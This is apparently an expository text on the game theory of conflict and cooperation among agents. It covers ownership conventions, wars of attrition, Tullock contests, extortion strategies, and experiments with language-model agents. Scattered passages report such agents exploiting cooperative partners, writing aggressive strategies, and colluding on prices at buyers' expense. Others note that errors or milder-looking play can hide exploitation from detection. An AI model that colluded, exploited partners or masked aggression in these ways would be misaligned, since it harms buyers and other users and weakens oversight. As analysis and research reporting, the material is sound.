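Rivals of equal strength can avoid fighting if they have a convention for who gives way. In the usual convention, the owner fights and the intruder yields. Suppose every agent follows it, with the original costs, and each is the owner in half its meetings. Each agent then gets 4 half the time and 0 half the time, an average of 2. A newcomer that always fights gets 4 against intruders but loses 3 on average against owners, so it averages 0.5. A newcomer that never fights gets 2 as an owner, since it shares with the intruder, and 0 as an intruder, so it averages 1. Both newcomers average less than 2, so neither can spread.

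This result does not depend on owners being stronger or needing the prize more. The opposite rule, under which owners yield to intruders, is just as stable, and at least one species of spider seems to follow it. The agents only need to recognise which of them is the owner. If, in one meeting out of ten, both agents believed they had arrived first, the average payoff would fall to 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−3) = 1.5.

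Maynard Smith reports an experiment by the primatologist Hans Kummer on hamadryas baboons, whose males may fight over females. Kummer left a male and an unfamiliar female together for 15 minutes while a second male watched. When he let the second male in, it did not fight the first for the female. Kummer later swapped the males' roles and used another female, and again the male that had been with the female first kept her. Since each male gave way once, a difference in strength could hardly explain the result.

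Software has used similar rules for decades. A program that locks a file usually keeps the lock until it finishes, and other programs wait. Learning agents that compete for territory without such a rule would have to discover one by trial and error.

The convention also depends on a large enough penalty for losing a fight. If the penalty is only 3, an agent that always fights averages 0.5 against owners and 4 against intruders, or 2.25 overall. This is more than the 2 it would get by respecting ownership, so the convention breaks down.

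### Waiting the other side out

Game theorists call a contest a war of attrition when neither side can injure the other and whoever persists longer wins. For example, two agents might keep retrying for the same locked file, each using up resources with every attempt. In Maynard Smith's version, each side decides in advance the largest loss it will accept before giving up. The contest ends when the less persistent side reaches its limit, so both lose the lower of the two amounts, and the winner also gets V.

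No fixed limit on the cost an agent will bear is stable. If the prize is worth 4 and everyone gives up at a cost of 1, an agent that holds out slightly longer wins every time. If everyone holds out to 5, it is better to leave immediately. The stable strategy is to draw the limit at random from an exponential distribution whose average is the value of the prize, V. An opponent still in the contest is then equally likely to give up at any moment, however long the contest has lasted. Holding out for a small extra cost d brings a d/V chance of winning V, so the expected gain equals the cost. Every limit therefore earns 0 on average, the same as leaving immediately. The two sides together spend, on average, as much as the prize is worth. In about 13.5 per cent of contests both persist past V, so even the winner makes a loss.

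Maynard Smith explains that this does not necessarily mean starvation, because V measures only how much better the prize is than the loser's next alternative, such as another piece of food. The group would still do best with very short contests. Revealing how long it will hold out does not help an animal either, since a rival could use the information to outlast it. Observations of Siamese fighting fish fitted both predictions rather well. Their contests varied greatly in length, and the eventual loser behaved much like the eventual winner until near the end.

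A convention can also end this waste. If both sides notice who arrived first and the later arrival always gives up at once, each averages V/2 instead of zero. Maynard Smith compares the rule to tossing a coin, which rational contestants would agree to do.

### Fighting as spending

Economists usually treat fighting as a use of resources that could have produced something. Hirshleifer, in *The Dark Side of the Force*, notes that a runner can win a race by running faster or by tripping the opponent. Conflict redistributes wealth and wastes some of it, without adding to the total as production does.

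The standard model of such spending is a contest named after the economist Gordon Tullock. Suppose n agents compete for a prize V. Each agent i spends xᵢ, which it cannot recover, and wins with probability xᵢ/X, where X is the total that all of them spend. Its expected payoff is

V × xᵢ/X − xᵢ

One more unit of spending raises the agent's chance of winning by (X − xᵢ)/X², so the agent gains by spending more until V(X − xᵢ)/X² = 1. Equal rivals all spend the same amount x, so X = nx. Substituting this into the condition gives x = V(n − 1)/n² for each agent and V(n − 1)/n in total.

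With a prize of 4, two rivals spend 1 each, or half the prize between them. Each has an even chance of winning and keeps 1 on average, compared with 2 if they divided the prize peacefully. Ten rivals spend only 0.36 each, but their total is 3.6, or 90 per cent of the prize. Each keeps 0.04 on average instead of 0.4. The spending is collectively self-defeating, but an agent that cut its spending alone would do even worse.

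Some of this spending involves no aggression. In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, agents sent millions of requests to win a few places, which was wasteful but damaged no one. The formula applies equally to agents that spend resources attacking one another, but it assumes a fixed prize. Hausken points out in *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models* that when the contestants produce the wealth they fight over, an additional agent also enlarges the total.

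Caruso works through an early model by Hirshleifer in *An Introduction to the Economics of Conflict*. Two sides have resources n₁ and n₂, which each divides between production and fighting. Everything they produce goes into a common pot, and each side's share of the pot equals its share of the total fighting effort. In equilibrium, each side puts (n₁ + n₂)/4 into fighting, so half of all resources go to fighting, and the two sides end up with equal incomes.

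Suppose one company's agents control 8 units of computing power and another's control 4. Each side puts 3 units into fighting and the rest into production. Together they produce 5 + 1 = 6, and each gets 3. Compared with peace, the richer side loses 5 and the poorer side only 1. Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. The poorer side has more to gain from seizing output than from producing it, so it devotes a larger share of its resources to fighting.

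When the richer side has more than three times the poorer side's resources, the poorer side puts everything into fighting and gains from the conflict. With 16 units against 2, the richer side's best reply is to spend 4 units on fighting and produce 12. It keeps 8 units of that output, and the poorer side gets 4, twice what it would have had in peace. Total output falls from 18 to 12, but the conflict is not collectively self-defeating in the strict sense, because the poorer side prefers it.

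Complete peace cannot be an equilibrium of this model, because if neither side put any effort into fighting, a tiny effort by one would win the whole output. This result depends on the assumption that the ratio of efforts decides the outcome. If the difference decides it, an agent that makes no effort still has some chance against one that makes a little. In one common formula, an agent that puts effort s into fighting an unarmed rival wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−γs)), where γ measures how sensitive the outcome is to effort. The first unit of effort then raises the chance of winning by about γ/4. For a fixed prize of 4, this adds about γ to the agent's expected winnings. If γ is below 1, that gain is smaller than the effort, so neither side arms.

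*A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* analyses a model based on such differences and finds four kinds of equilibrium, which it calls peace, submission, insurgency and war. In the model, better weapons often drive conflict and less often resolve it. Caruso describes a model by Stergios Skaperdas in which peace can also be one-sided, with only one side arming and receiving its best possible payoff. This happens only if weapons are fairly ineffective and the armed side gives up less production by arming than its rival would.

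### The decisiveness of force

The decisiveness of force is how much an advantage in effort matters. A common model raises each side's effort, x₁ and x₂, to a power m, so that the first side's odds of winning are (x₁/x₂)^m. An agent that spends twice as much as its rival wins 59 per cent of the time if m = 0.5, 67 per cent if m = 1, 80 per cent if m = 2 and 97 per cent if m = 5. Greater decisiveness also encourages spending. Two equal rivals in Tullock's contest together spend a quarter of the prize's value at m = 0.5, half at m = 1 and all of it at m = 2.

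Decisiveness is central to Hirshleifer's *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), which asks when rivals with no ruler over them can keep contesting resources indefinitely. He used "anarchy" to mean this kind of order rather than chaos, and his examples in the 1996 book version include territorial animals, Chicago gangs during Prohibition and nations competing for the world's resources. He concluded that such an order lasts only if returns to fighting effort diminish strongly, meaning decisiveness is low enough, and each contestant's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive. Otherwise anarchy gives way to another arrangement, such as control by one winner.

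Whether a stronger agent's lead grows or shrinks depends on how decisive the fighting is. Suppose one agent holds 60 of a server's 100 units of memory and another holds 40. In every round, both put the same fraction of their holdings into fighting, and they then divide the server in the ratio of their efforts raised to the power m, where a higher m means a more decisive fight. After one round, the ratio of their holdings goes from 1.5 to 1.5^m. At m = 0.5, the division moves to about 55 and 45, then 53 and 47, and the lead gradually disappears. At m = 2, it moves to about 69 and 31, then 84 and 16, then 96 and 4. The lead shrinks whenever m is below 1, but when m is above 1, the winner of each round can use its gains to win by more in the next.

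In the same calculation, small differences in effort bring larger rewards as force becomes more decisive. If one agent regularly devotes a 10 per cent larger fraction of its memory to fighting than the other, the division settles at 52 and 48 when m = 0.5, but at 70 and 30 when m = 0.9. Both agents therefore fight harder when m is higher. If each chooses the fraction that leaves it the most memory for its own work in the long run, both choose m/(2 − m). At m = 0.5 that is a third of their memory, which leaves each 33 units for work. At m = 0.9 it is 82 per cent, which leaves each 9. If an agent needs 15 units to run at all, the contest cannot continue at m = 0.9, even though neither agent is ahead.

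The result also depends on each side acting as a single unit. Hausken (2006), in *The stability of anarchy and breakdown of production*, places the breakdown in Hirshleifer's model at a decisiveness above one. He finds that groups whose members each decide how much to contribute can keep fighting and producing well beyond that level. Everyone in such a group shares the gains, but each member uses its own resources to fight, so members tend to put less into fighting. Two loosely organised groups of agents might therefore reach a lasting stalemate where two centrally controlled fleets would fight until one won.

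Avoiding open conflict can also be expensive. In the basic model in *Endogenous Destruction in Conflict* (Chang and Luo, 2017), two equal sides both spend more on arms to protect a negotiated settlement than they would spend on fighting. Fighting also destroys goods, so whether they settle or fight depends on how destructive fighting is.

Patience can also favour war. The discount factor calculation for the Prisoner's Dilemma suggested that agents have more reason to share when they care about the future. But *Economics of Conflict*, an overview of this research, reports that longer time horizons can cause conflict instead of settlement. This can happen when a victory is permanent. Suppose two agents dispute a resource worth 4 a round. Under an armed truce, each gets 2 a round and spends 1 of it on defence, leaving it 1. In a war, each agent loses 2 now and has an even chance of holding the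 whole resource in every later round, with no rival to guard against. At a discount factor of 0.5, the truce is worth 2 and the war 0. At 0.9, the truce is worth 10 and the war 16. War becomes the better choice above 0.75, because a patient agent gives more weight to the later rounds, when the winner has no rival.

The Prisoner's Dilemma calculation gave the opposite result because the victim could retaliate in every later round. The argument that aggression undermines itself holds only if the aggressor suffers the consequences before it has won or left, and decisive force makes that less likely. The research agent in the earlier example could delete files worth 6 to the accounts agent only because it could still reach them after the lock-out. If the lock-out has probability d of leaving the research agent unable to respond, the accounts agent expects 5 − 6(1 − d) from attacking and 3 from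 sharing. Attacking is better than sharing for the accounts agent when d exceeds two thirds.

If both agents can launch such an attack, each has a reason to strike first. The outcome therefore depends heavily on what the victim can do after a lock-out, including when the agents are language models. An operator can reduce d by keeping a method of restoring revoked logins that neither agent can disable. But restoring a login also makes losing less harmful, and in the Hawk-Dove game that alone would encourage more agents to fight. The operator could avoid this by taking the memory back from the attacker at the same time, which would make winning worth less.

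## Exploiting partners in repeated games

An agent can exploit a partner without disabling it, for example by leaving the partner to do all the work on a joint task. The victim can refuse to cooperate the next time they meet. Whether that threat deters exploitation depends on the payoffs and the discount factor.

### When retaliation deters exploitation

Grim Trigger is the strategy of sharing until the partner first defects and then defecting in every later round. Against it, an agent that always shares earns R a round, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. An agent that defects now gets T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Sharing is at least as good if

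R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this gives the earlier threshold of 0.5. If the temptation T rises to 9, the threshold rises to 0.75. A milder punishment also raises it. If each agent had a spare machine and still earned 2.5 a round during a mutual lock-out, the threshold would be 0.8. The threat is credible because permanent mutual lock-out is itself an equilibrium.

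Tit for Tat is a more forgiving strategy that shares in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. An agent can exploit it once, then return to sharing and accept one round of retaliation. The agent gains T − R = 2 now and loses R − S = 3 in the next round, so Tit for Tat deters exploitation only if δ is at least two thirds. Grim Trigger deters less patient partners too, but it never shares again after a single mistake.

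### What weakens the threat

Retaliation cannot deter exploitation in a last round that both agents know is coming, so both defect in that round whatever happened before. Nothing they do in the second-to-last round can then affect the last one, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* notes that mutual defection is the only equilibrium when the number of rounds is fixed and known. The political scientist Robert Axelrod (2000) points out that even egoists have an incentive to cooperate if they do not know when the game will end.

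Language model agents seem to follow this logic gradually. In Yao, Chen and Zhang's *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), Gemini Pro agents bid for parts of a fixed resource over ten rounds. Each agent paid its bid and received a share in proportion to it, as in Tullock's contest. When the resource was worth 2 to each of two agents, both would bid 0.5 in equilibrium and earn 0.5. If both cut their bids to 0.1, each would earn 0.9. The agents moved toward low bids, but their instructions had explained the advantage of doing so and told them to punish exploitation. Yao and colleagues then fitted a model to the agents' choices and written reasoning. In that model, the weight an agent gives to the others' payoffs is proportional to the number of rounds left, so it shrinks as the game goes on.

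Anonymity also weakens the threat of retaliation. Suppose an attack gains an agent 2 now, but the victim has probability r of identifying the agent and retaliating permanently, which reduces the agent's payoff by 2 in every later round. The expected loss is 2rδ/(1 − δ), so the attack is unprofitable if r ≥ (1 − δ)/δ. Victims must therefore identify at least one attacker in nine at δ = 0.9, and two in three at δ = 0.6. An agent that can register a new account after each attack may bring r close to zero. In the bidding game, agents that saw only the total of all bids, and so could not tell who had bid high, failed to reach the cooperative outcome.

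Cooperation is also harder to sustain in large groups, especially when players make errors, as *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* notes. An agent that withdraws its contribution to punish one free-rider also punishes everyone who contributed.

Errors can start a conflict between two agents that both want to cooperate. If each agent makes the wrong move 10 per cent of the time, two Grim Trigger agents will make their first mistake after about five rounds on average, and cooperation then ends for good. After a single mistake, two Tit for Tat agents take turns defecting, and a further mistake can leave them both defecting. In the long run, they spend equal time in each of the four possible outcomes and average 2.25 a round instead of 3, however rare the mistakes are. Misreading a move has the same effect as making a mistaken one. In Anthropic's experiment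 with conflicting orders, for example, agents mistook each other's obedience for hostility.

Occasional forgiveness stops these chains of retaliation. According to *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, a generous version of Tit for Tat that sometimes cooperates after its partner defects is more stable than the strict version when moves can go wrong. But an agent that forgives too often can be exploited. If it forgives with probability q, a partner that defects once gains 2 now and loses an average of 3(1 − q) in the next round. A very patient partner therefore gains overall by defecting when q exceeds one third.

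An exploiter may also leave before its victim can retaliate. If it can always find a new partner that knows nothing about it, it earns 5 in every round. If each search takes one idle round, it earns 5 every other round, and an agent with a discount factor above two thirds would do better to stay and share. The victim can leave too, and where partners are hard to find, it may punish the exploiter this way with less loss to itself than in a long feud.

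### Axelrod's tournaments

An agent seldom knows in advance how a partner will respond. Around 1980, Axelrod tested which strategies do well against a wide range of partners. He invited people to submit programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and every program played every other. Tit for Tat, which Anatol Rapoport submitted, won the first tournament against 13 other entries. Axelrod sent an analysis of the results to everyone who entered the second tournament, which attracted 62 entries from six countries. Rapoport resubmitted Tit for Tat, and it won again.

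Tit for Tat never scores more than its partner in a match, because it defects only after the partner has. It won because both players scored well in many of its matches. Fourteen of the top fifteen programs in the second tournament were never the first to defect, compared with only one of the bottom fifteen.

Several entrants tried to exploit forgiving opponents. The program TESTER defected on the first move and cooperated if the other side retaliated. If it met no retaliation, it defected on every other move after the third. TRANQUILIZER cooperated for a dozen or two moves before its first unprovoked defection. Both took points from lenient programs, but TESTER finished 46th and TRANQUILIZER 27th because other opponents punished them.

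HARRINGTON, which finished eighth, was the only program among the top fifteen that defected without provocation. Axelrod simulated many generations in which each program left copies in proportion to its score against the current mix of programs. HARRINGTON's share of the population grew for about 200 generations. By then the weak programs it exploited were dying out, and its share began to fall. By the thousandth generation it was extinct, while Tit for Tat was the most common program and still growing.

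A simplified population shows how this can happen. Suppose exploiters average 4 points a round against weak programs, 2 against firm ones and 1 against each other. Firm and weak programs both average 3 against all other programs, but against exploiters, firm programs average 2 and weak ones 1.5. Exploiters outscore firm programs only while weak programs make up more than half of the population. But exploitation keeps the weak programs' scores below those of the firm ones, so the weak programs' share of the population shrinks until the exploiters lose their advantage.

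HARRINGTON's strategy defeated itself only in the long run, and only because Axelrod's simulation introduced no new programs. If developers keep releasing naive agents, an exploiter may never run out of victims. An agent that runs for only the equivalent of 50 generations would also finish before exploiting the others began to hurt it.

The ranking also depended partly on luck. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, recovered the original program code and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for Tat won about 63 per cent of the runs, and a more elaborate variant by Otto Borufsen won 31 per cent. HARRINGTON rose to fifth place, averaging 2.83 points a round to Tit for Tat's 2.88, and won 2.3 per cent of the runs. Knight and colleagues conclude that the original field especially favoured Tit for Tat. In more varied fields,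 and when programs could make moves by mistake, several less famous entries did well.

### Extortion

TESTER and HARRINGTON searched for partners that did not retaliate. An agent can also exploit a partner that responds intelligently, by rewarding it just enough to keep it cooperating. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed how to do this with a strategy that remembers only the last round. If X extorts Y, their average payoffs s satisfy

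s_X − P = χ(s_Y − P)

X alone sets the extortion factor χ, which is greater than 1. With χ = 3, X's gain above the mutual defection payoff is three times Y's.

One strategy that enforces χ = 3 works as follows. Gains are payoffs minus P, which is 1.

| Last round | X's gain | Y's gain | X's gain − 3 × Y's | Chance that X cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 85% |
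| Only X cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 50% |
| Only Y cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 = 27% |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives a short proof that such a strategy works. X's last move counts as 1 if X cooperated and 0 if X defected. The chance that X cooperates next differs from this number by the value in the fourth column divided by 26. Over a long game these differences must average zero, because X's rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling. The fourth column must therefore average zero too, so X's average gain is exactly three times Y's, whatever Y does.

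Y's best reply is to cooperate in every round, which earns Y 1.91 and X 3.73. X gets more than the 3 it would earn from mutual cooperation, but their combined payoff is 5.64 instead of 6. If Y always defects, both earn 1. With χ = 5, X earns 3.94 and Y earns 1.59. As χ rises further, Y's payoff from cooperating approaches 1, so Y has less and less reason to cooperate.

Two extortioners cannot both gain three times as much as the other. If X's gain is χ times Y's and Y's gain is χ times X's, then X's gain is χ² times itself. Since χ is greater than 1, both gains must be zero, so each earns P. As the last row of the table shows, neither ever cooperates after mutual defection, so once both defect, they defect in every later round.

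### Whether extortion can spread

A population of extortioners fails the first condition for evolutionary stability, because a rare agent that always cooperates earns 1.91 among them, while they earn 1 from one another. A rare extortioner among agents that always cooperate earns 3.73, while the cooperators earn 3 from one another. With only these two strategies, the population would settle at four ninths extortioners, with an average payoff of 2.52. Extortion is then an advantage only while it is fairly rare, as attacking was in the Hawk-Dove game. But this mixture would not last if agents that always defect entered it, because they would average 3.22, earning 5 from the cooperators and 1 from the extortioners.

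In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, Adami and Hintze (2012) studied a related strategy that holds its partner's payoff at 2 a round. They tested it against Pavlov, which repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3 and changes it after earning 1 or 0. The coercive strategy won every match, earning 2.45 a round to Pavlov's 2. But when each strategy played copies of itself, the coercive one earned only 2 and Pavlov earned 3, so Pavlov drove it to extinction whatever their starting shares of the population.

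Extortioners would avoid this problem if they could recognise one another, cooperate among themselves and extort everyone else. Adami and Hintze find that such a strategy can be evolutionarily stable, but they expect the advantage to be short-lived because other strategies would evolve to counteract the recognition. This exception may matter more for AI agents than for animals, because a company could give its agents a cryptographic signature that others cannot copy. Outsiders could still learn to avoid or refuse every agent that carries it.

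Extortion also survives in very small populations, but Hilbe and colleagues found that it lost its advantage once the population exceeded about ten players. In a population of two, an extortioner never meets another extortioner and needs only to outscore its one rival. Outscoring rivals would also be enough if a developer kept whichever agent ranked first. In larger populations, extortion can help cooperation emerge. Extortioners earn as much as defectors in a population of defectors, so they can become common by chance. Unlike defectors, they reward cooperation, which allows strategies such as Pavlov to spread and then replace them.

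The most successful strategies in larger populations were almost the reverse of extortion. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe generous strategies, which accept the larger part of any shortfall from the mutual cooperation payoff and so never outscore their partners. Simulated populations of 100 players that started from extortion still evolved toward generosity. In further simulations with a wider range of strategies, populations spent over 100 times as long near the most robust generous strategies as chance would predict. But in a large population, a generous strategy could resist replacement only if its partner bore a shortfall at least half as large as its own.

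*Physics Breakthrough Disproves Fundamental Assumptions of the Chicago School* (2023) describes a similar result from their earlier rerun of Axelrod's tournament. Extortion strategies won the most head-to-head matches, but a generous strategy earned the most points, beating Tit for Tat.

### Partners that learn and partners that refuse

Selection removes extortioners from a large population because they do badly when they meet one another. An extortioner with a single partner does not have this problem, and its success depends on how that partner adapts.

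Press and Dyson simulated an extortioner with a fixed strategy (χ = 5) against a partner that kept making small changes to its own strategy, each of which raised its payoff. In every run, the partner ended up cooperating fully, receiving 1.59 a round while the extortioner received 3.94. An independent learner, which treats other agents as part of its environment, is in much the same position. It correctly learns that cooperation yields a higher payoff than defection, but it cannot represent the possibility that the extortioner would offer better terms if the learner refused to cooperate.

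A partner that understands this possibility can refuse by defecting until the terms improve. Against an extortioner with χ = 3, refusing lowers the partner's payoff by 0.91 a round compared with giving in, and lowers the extortioner's by 2.73. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. *Outlearning extortioners* calls partners that hold out "unbending" and finds that they can foster fairness and cooperation. But refusal works only if the extortioner adjusts in response. If the extortioner's strategy is fixed, refusing just leaves the partner worse off.

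The side that adapts more slowly therefore has the advantage. Hilbe and colleagues simulated this with separate populations of hosts and the smaller organisms living inside them. When both evolved at the same speed, neither could extort the other. When the smaller organisms evolved faster, they gained at first, but the hosts later evolved extortion and took more than 90 per cent of the surplus. An extortioner that adapts too readily loses its advantage. Once its partner always cooperates, the extortioner can earn more by always defecting, and the partner then stops cooperating.

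An agent that a developer retrains every night to raise its own score is probably easier to extort than one whose strategy rarely changes. But the agent that rarely changes may fail to detect when a partner is offering it fair terms.

People can also be in the position of the learner. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, participants played against programs that used either extortionate or generous strategies. When the game was long and participants knew their partner was a computer, extortion earned the program more than generosity did. By the end, more than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than the payoff for mutual cooperation. Participants may have seen little point in resisting a program they knew could not be shamed or persuaded.

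Some agents choose their moves partly for the effect on what a partner will learn, and researchers call them learning-aware. Suppose two of them meet, and each can either commit to extortion with χ = 3 or accommodate the other by cooperating:

| | Other extorts | Other accommodates |
|---|---|---|
| **Extorts** | 1 | 3.73 |
| **Accommodates** | 1.91 | 3 |

These payoffs have the same order as in a Hawk-Dove game with costly fights. Each agent earns more by extorting its partner unless the partner will not give in, in which case the agent earns more by giving in itself. According to *Physics Breakthrough Disproves Fundamental Assumptions of the Chicago School*, Stewart and Plotkin expected two such players to start by trying to extort each other, and both to earn little. That gives both a reason to look for another arrangement. Press and Dyson suggest that both could agree to use a strategy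 that fixes the other's payoff at 3. Neither could then raise its own payoff by defecting, and each could punish the other for breaking the agreement.

The outcome between two agents depends on whether either can commit first. If one can publish an extortionate strategy that its developer will not change, the other does best to give in. A public commitment to refuse extortion could instead leave a potential extortioner with nothing to gain.

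### Tournaments between language models

Experiments with language models test several of these predictions. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments in which models chose each move themselves. Each main tournament began with 24 agents, two for each of ten classic strategies, a Gemini model and an OpenAI model. In each of five phases, every pair of agents played a match, and the strategies then reproduced according to their average score per move. The models were told the chance that a match would end after each round.

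A 10 per cent chance of ending corresponds to a discount factor of 0.9, 25 per cent to 0.75 and 75 per cent to 0.25. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threat of retaliation should therefore deter exploitation in the first two conditions and fail in the last. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o Mini were:

| Chance of ending | Gemini cooperation | GPT cooperation | Gemini agents at the end | GPT agents at the end |
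|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% | 2 | 3 |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% | 2 | 2 |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% | 16 | 0 |

Gemini behaved roughly as the formula predicts, but GPT-4o Mini did not. In the 75 per cent condition, Gemini spread by exploiting cooperative agents and had eliminated almost every rival by the fourth phase. The only other survivor was a version of Tit for Tat that opens with a defection. Gemini's success left the surviving agents worse off as a group, because from then on almost every match must have begun with mutual defection, which earns each player 1 point a round.

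Its occasional defections were less successful in longer games. When matches had a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round, it averaged 37.7 points a match against Pavlov, which can return to cooperation, but only 21.9 against Grim Trigger. But match lengths varied by chance and Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so small differences between populations mean little. Gemini's fall from 77 to 2 per cent cooperation is too large to dismiss as chance.

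Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, instead asked models to write whole strategies before play. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each of three prompt styles, and GPT-4o turned them into programs. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds. The researchers then simulated populations of 12 agents. They repeatedly replaced a randomly chosen agent with a copy of another, with higher scorers more likely to be copied, until the agents were all aggressive, all cooperative or all neutral.

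Aggressive strategies usually harmed their users. With the standard prompt, GPT-4o's aggressive strategies beat its cooperative ones, with an average payoff of 2.09 a round to 1.55, but two cooperative strategies playing each other earned 3.00 each. Aggression was hard to displace once it was common, because aggressive strategies earned 1.81 against each other, while a cooperative newcomer would earn only 1.55 against them. In a large population containing only these two types, aggression would spread if more than about 78 per cent of the population started out aggressive, and die out if the share was lower.

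Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, repeated the experiment with four newer models and 500 simulated populations per condition, up from 100 in the original. The table shows how often populations became entirely aggressive with the standard prompt. Each population began with either four agents of each attitude or eight aggressive agents out of twelve. In the conditions with errors, each move had a 10 per cent chance of being reversed.

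| Strategies written by | Equal start | Equal start, errors | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| *If attitude made no difference* | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

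When moves were free of errors, aggression was at a clear disadvantage for every model except GPT-4o, whose aggressive majorities took over about as often as expected by chance. Errors removed much of this disadvantage. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of populations taken over by an aggressive majority rose from 12 to 60 per cent. Willis and colleagues suggest that errors can hide aggression, because a partner cannot tell whether a defection was deliberate and so has less reason to retaliate. When the prompt instead described the game as a real-life situation, such as a trade negotiation, Gemini 2.5 Flash's aggressive majorities took over 77 per cent of populations with errors.

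When GPT-4o was asked to criticise and rewrite its aggressive strategies, their average score against cooperative strategies rose from 2.09 to 2.57, mainly because the rewritten strategies cooperated more. Gemini 3.1 Pro's aggressive strategies were unusually mild even with the standard prompt, cooperating in 63 per cent of rounds with cooperative partners. A model that gets better at aggression in this game may therefore look less aggressive, which would make its remaining exploitation harder to detect.

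The simulations probably understate some risks because the agents could not leave, change their names or disable a partner. Strategies also stayed fixed during each simulation, so no agent could learn to extort another. Zúñiga Bolívar mentions a later experiment by Willis's group with hundreds of agents, in which newer models produced worse collective outcomes than older ones. The difference from the earlier simulations may come from the larger population or a different selection process.

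### Sellers and buyers

The restraint that helps agents in these games can hurt people outside them. Suppose several sellers can each supply a product at a cost of 10 per unit, and buyers will take 100 units a round from the cheapest seller at any price up to 16. If all the sellers charge 16, they split a profit of 600 a round at the buyers' expense. A seller that charges slightly less earns nearly all of that profit for one round. If the others then cut their price to 10 for good, no seller earns a profit again.

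Restraint is worth (600/n)/(1 − δ) to each seller, and undercutting is worth about 600. Restraint therefore holds if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

This is the formula for the Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 600, R = 600/n and P = 0. Three sellers need a discount factor δ of at least 0.67, and eight need 0.875. Collusion is harder with more sellers because undercutting multiplies a seller's income by n. But if agents can check and change prices every minute, rounds are so short that δ may be very close to 1, and even a large group could sustain a high price.

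Anthropic tested a market in which three to eight agents had the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One argued that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

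Copies of one model may settle on the same price simply because they reason alike, so the experiment does not establish that the threat of retaliation sustained these prices. Similar reasoning can also lead agents to defect together, which may be why the agents in Anthropic's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma all defected at once, although they could also talk to one another. Defecting earns 5 if the partner cooperates and 1 if the partner also defects, so it averages 5 − 4c if the partner defects at the same moment with probability c. This is less than the 3 from continued cooperation when c exceeds one half, so betrayal is of little use to an agent whose partners are likely to defect at the same time.

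A price war in which prices stay above cost involves no aggression, but the sellers' undercutting still leaves them worse off as a group. Ending the war helps them at the buyers' expense. In the example, buyers pay 1,600 a round instead of 1,000, and if some stop buying at the higher price, buyers as a group lose more than the sellers gain. The sellers' owners also profit, but they may be liable for price-fixing they never ordered.

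A market operator may therefore want to weaken retaliation, while the operator of a shared server wants to strengthen it. Hiding each seller's prices from its rivals would make undercutting harder to punish and collusion harder to sustain. In Yao and colleagues' bidding game, agents failed to cooperate when they saw only total bids, which suggests that this could work. On the server, hiding each agent's memory use would protect an agent that took more than its share.

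## How learning and selection make agents aggressive

Willis and colleagues asked for the aggressive strategies in their simulations, but agents can also become aggressive without anyone intending it. This can happen when attacking others raises the reward they learn from, or when a developer keeps whichever agents finish ahead of their rivals.

### Scarce apples

Leibo and colleagues showed this in 2017 with two simple video games. In Gathering, two agents move around a grid and collect apples worth 1 each. Each apple grows back a fixed number of steps after an agent takes it, whereas the supply could run out in a later apple-harvesting study by Perolat and colleagues. Each agent can also fire a beam straight ahead. Two hits tag the other agent, which removes it from the game for a fixed time. Tagging earns no reward, so an agent benefits only by having the apples to itself while the other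 is gone.

The agents trained for 40 million steps, at first choosing almost all their moves at random. Leibo and colleagues measured aggression by how often an agent fired while both agents were in the game, and they varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a tagged agent stayed out. Agents learned to fire often when apples were scarce or tagged agents stayed out for long, and less often when apples were plentiful or tagged agents returned quickly. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When further training changed how often agents fired, they almost always fired more.

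Leibo and colleagues call the removal time the "cost of conflict", but it harms only the agent that gets hit. In Gathering, a longer removal gives the agent that fires more time alone with the apples. In the Hawk-Dove game, by contrast, greater harm to the loser makes fighting rarer, because the winner gains nothing from that harm.

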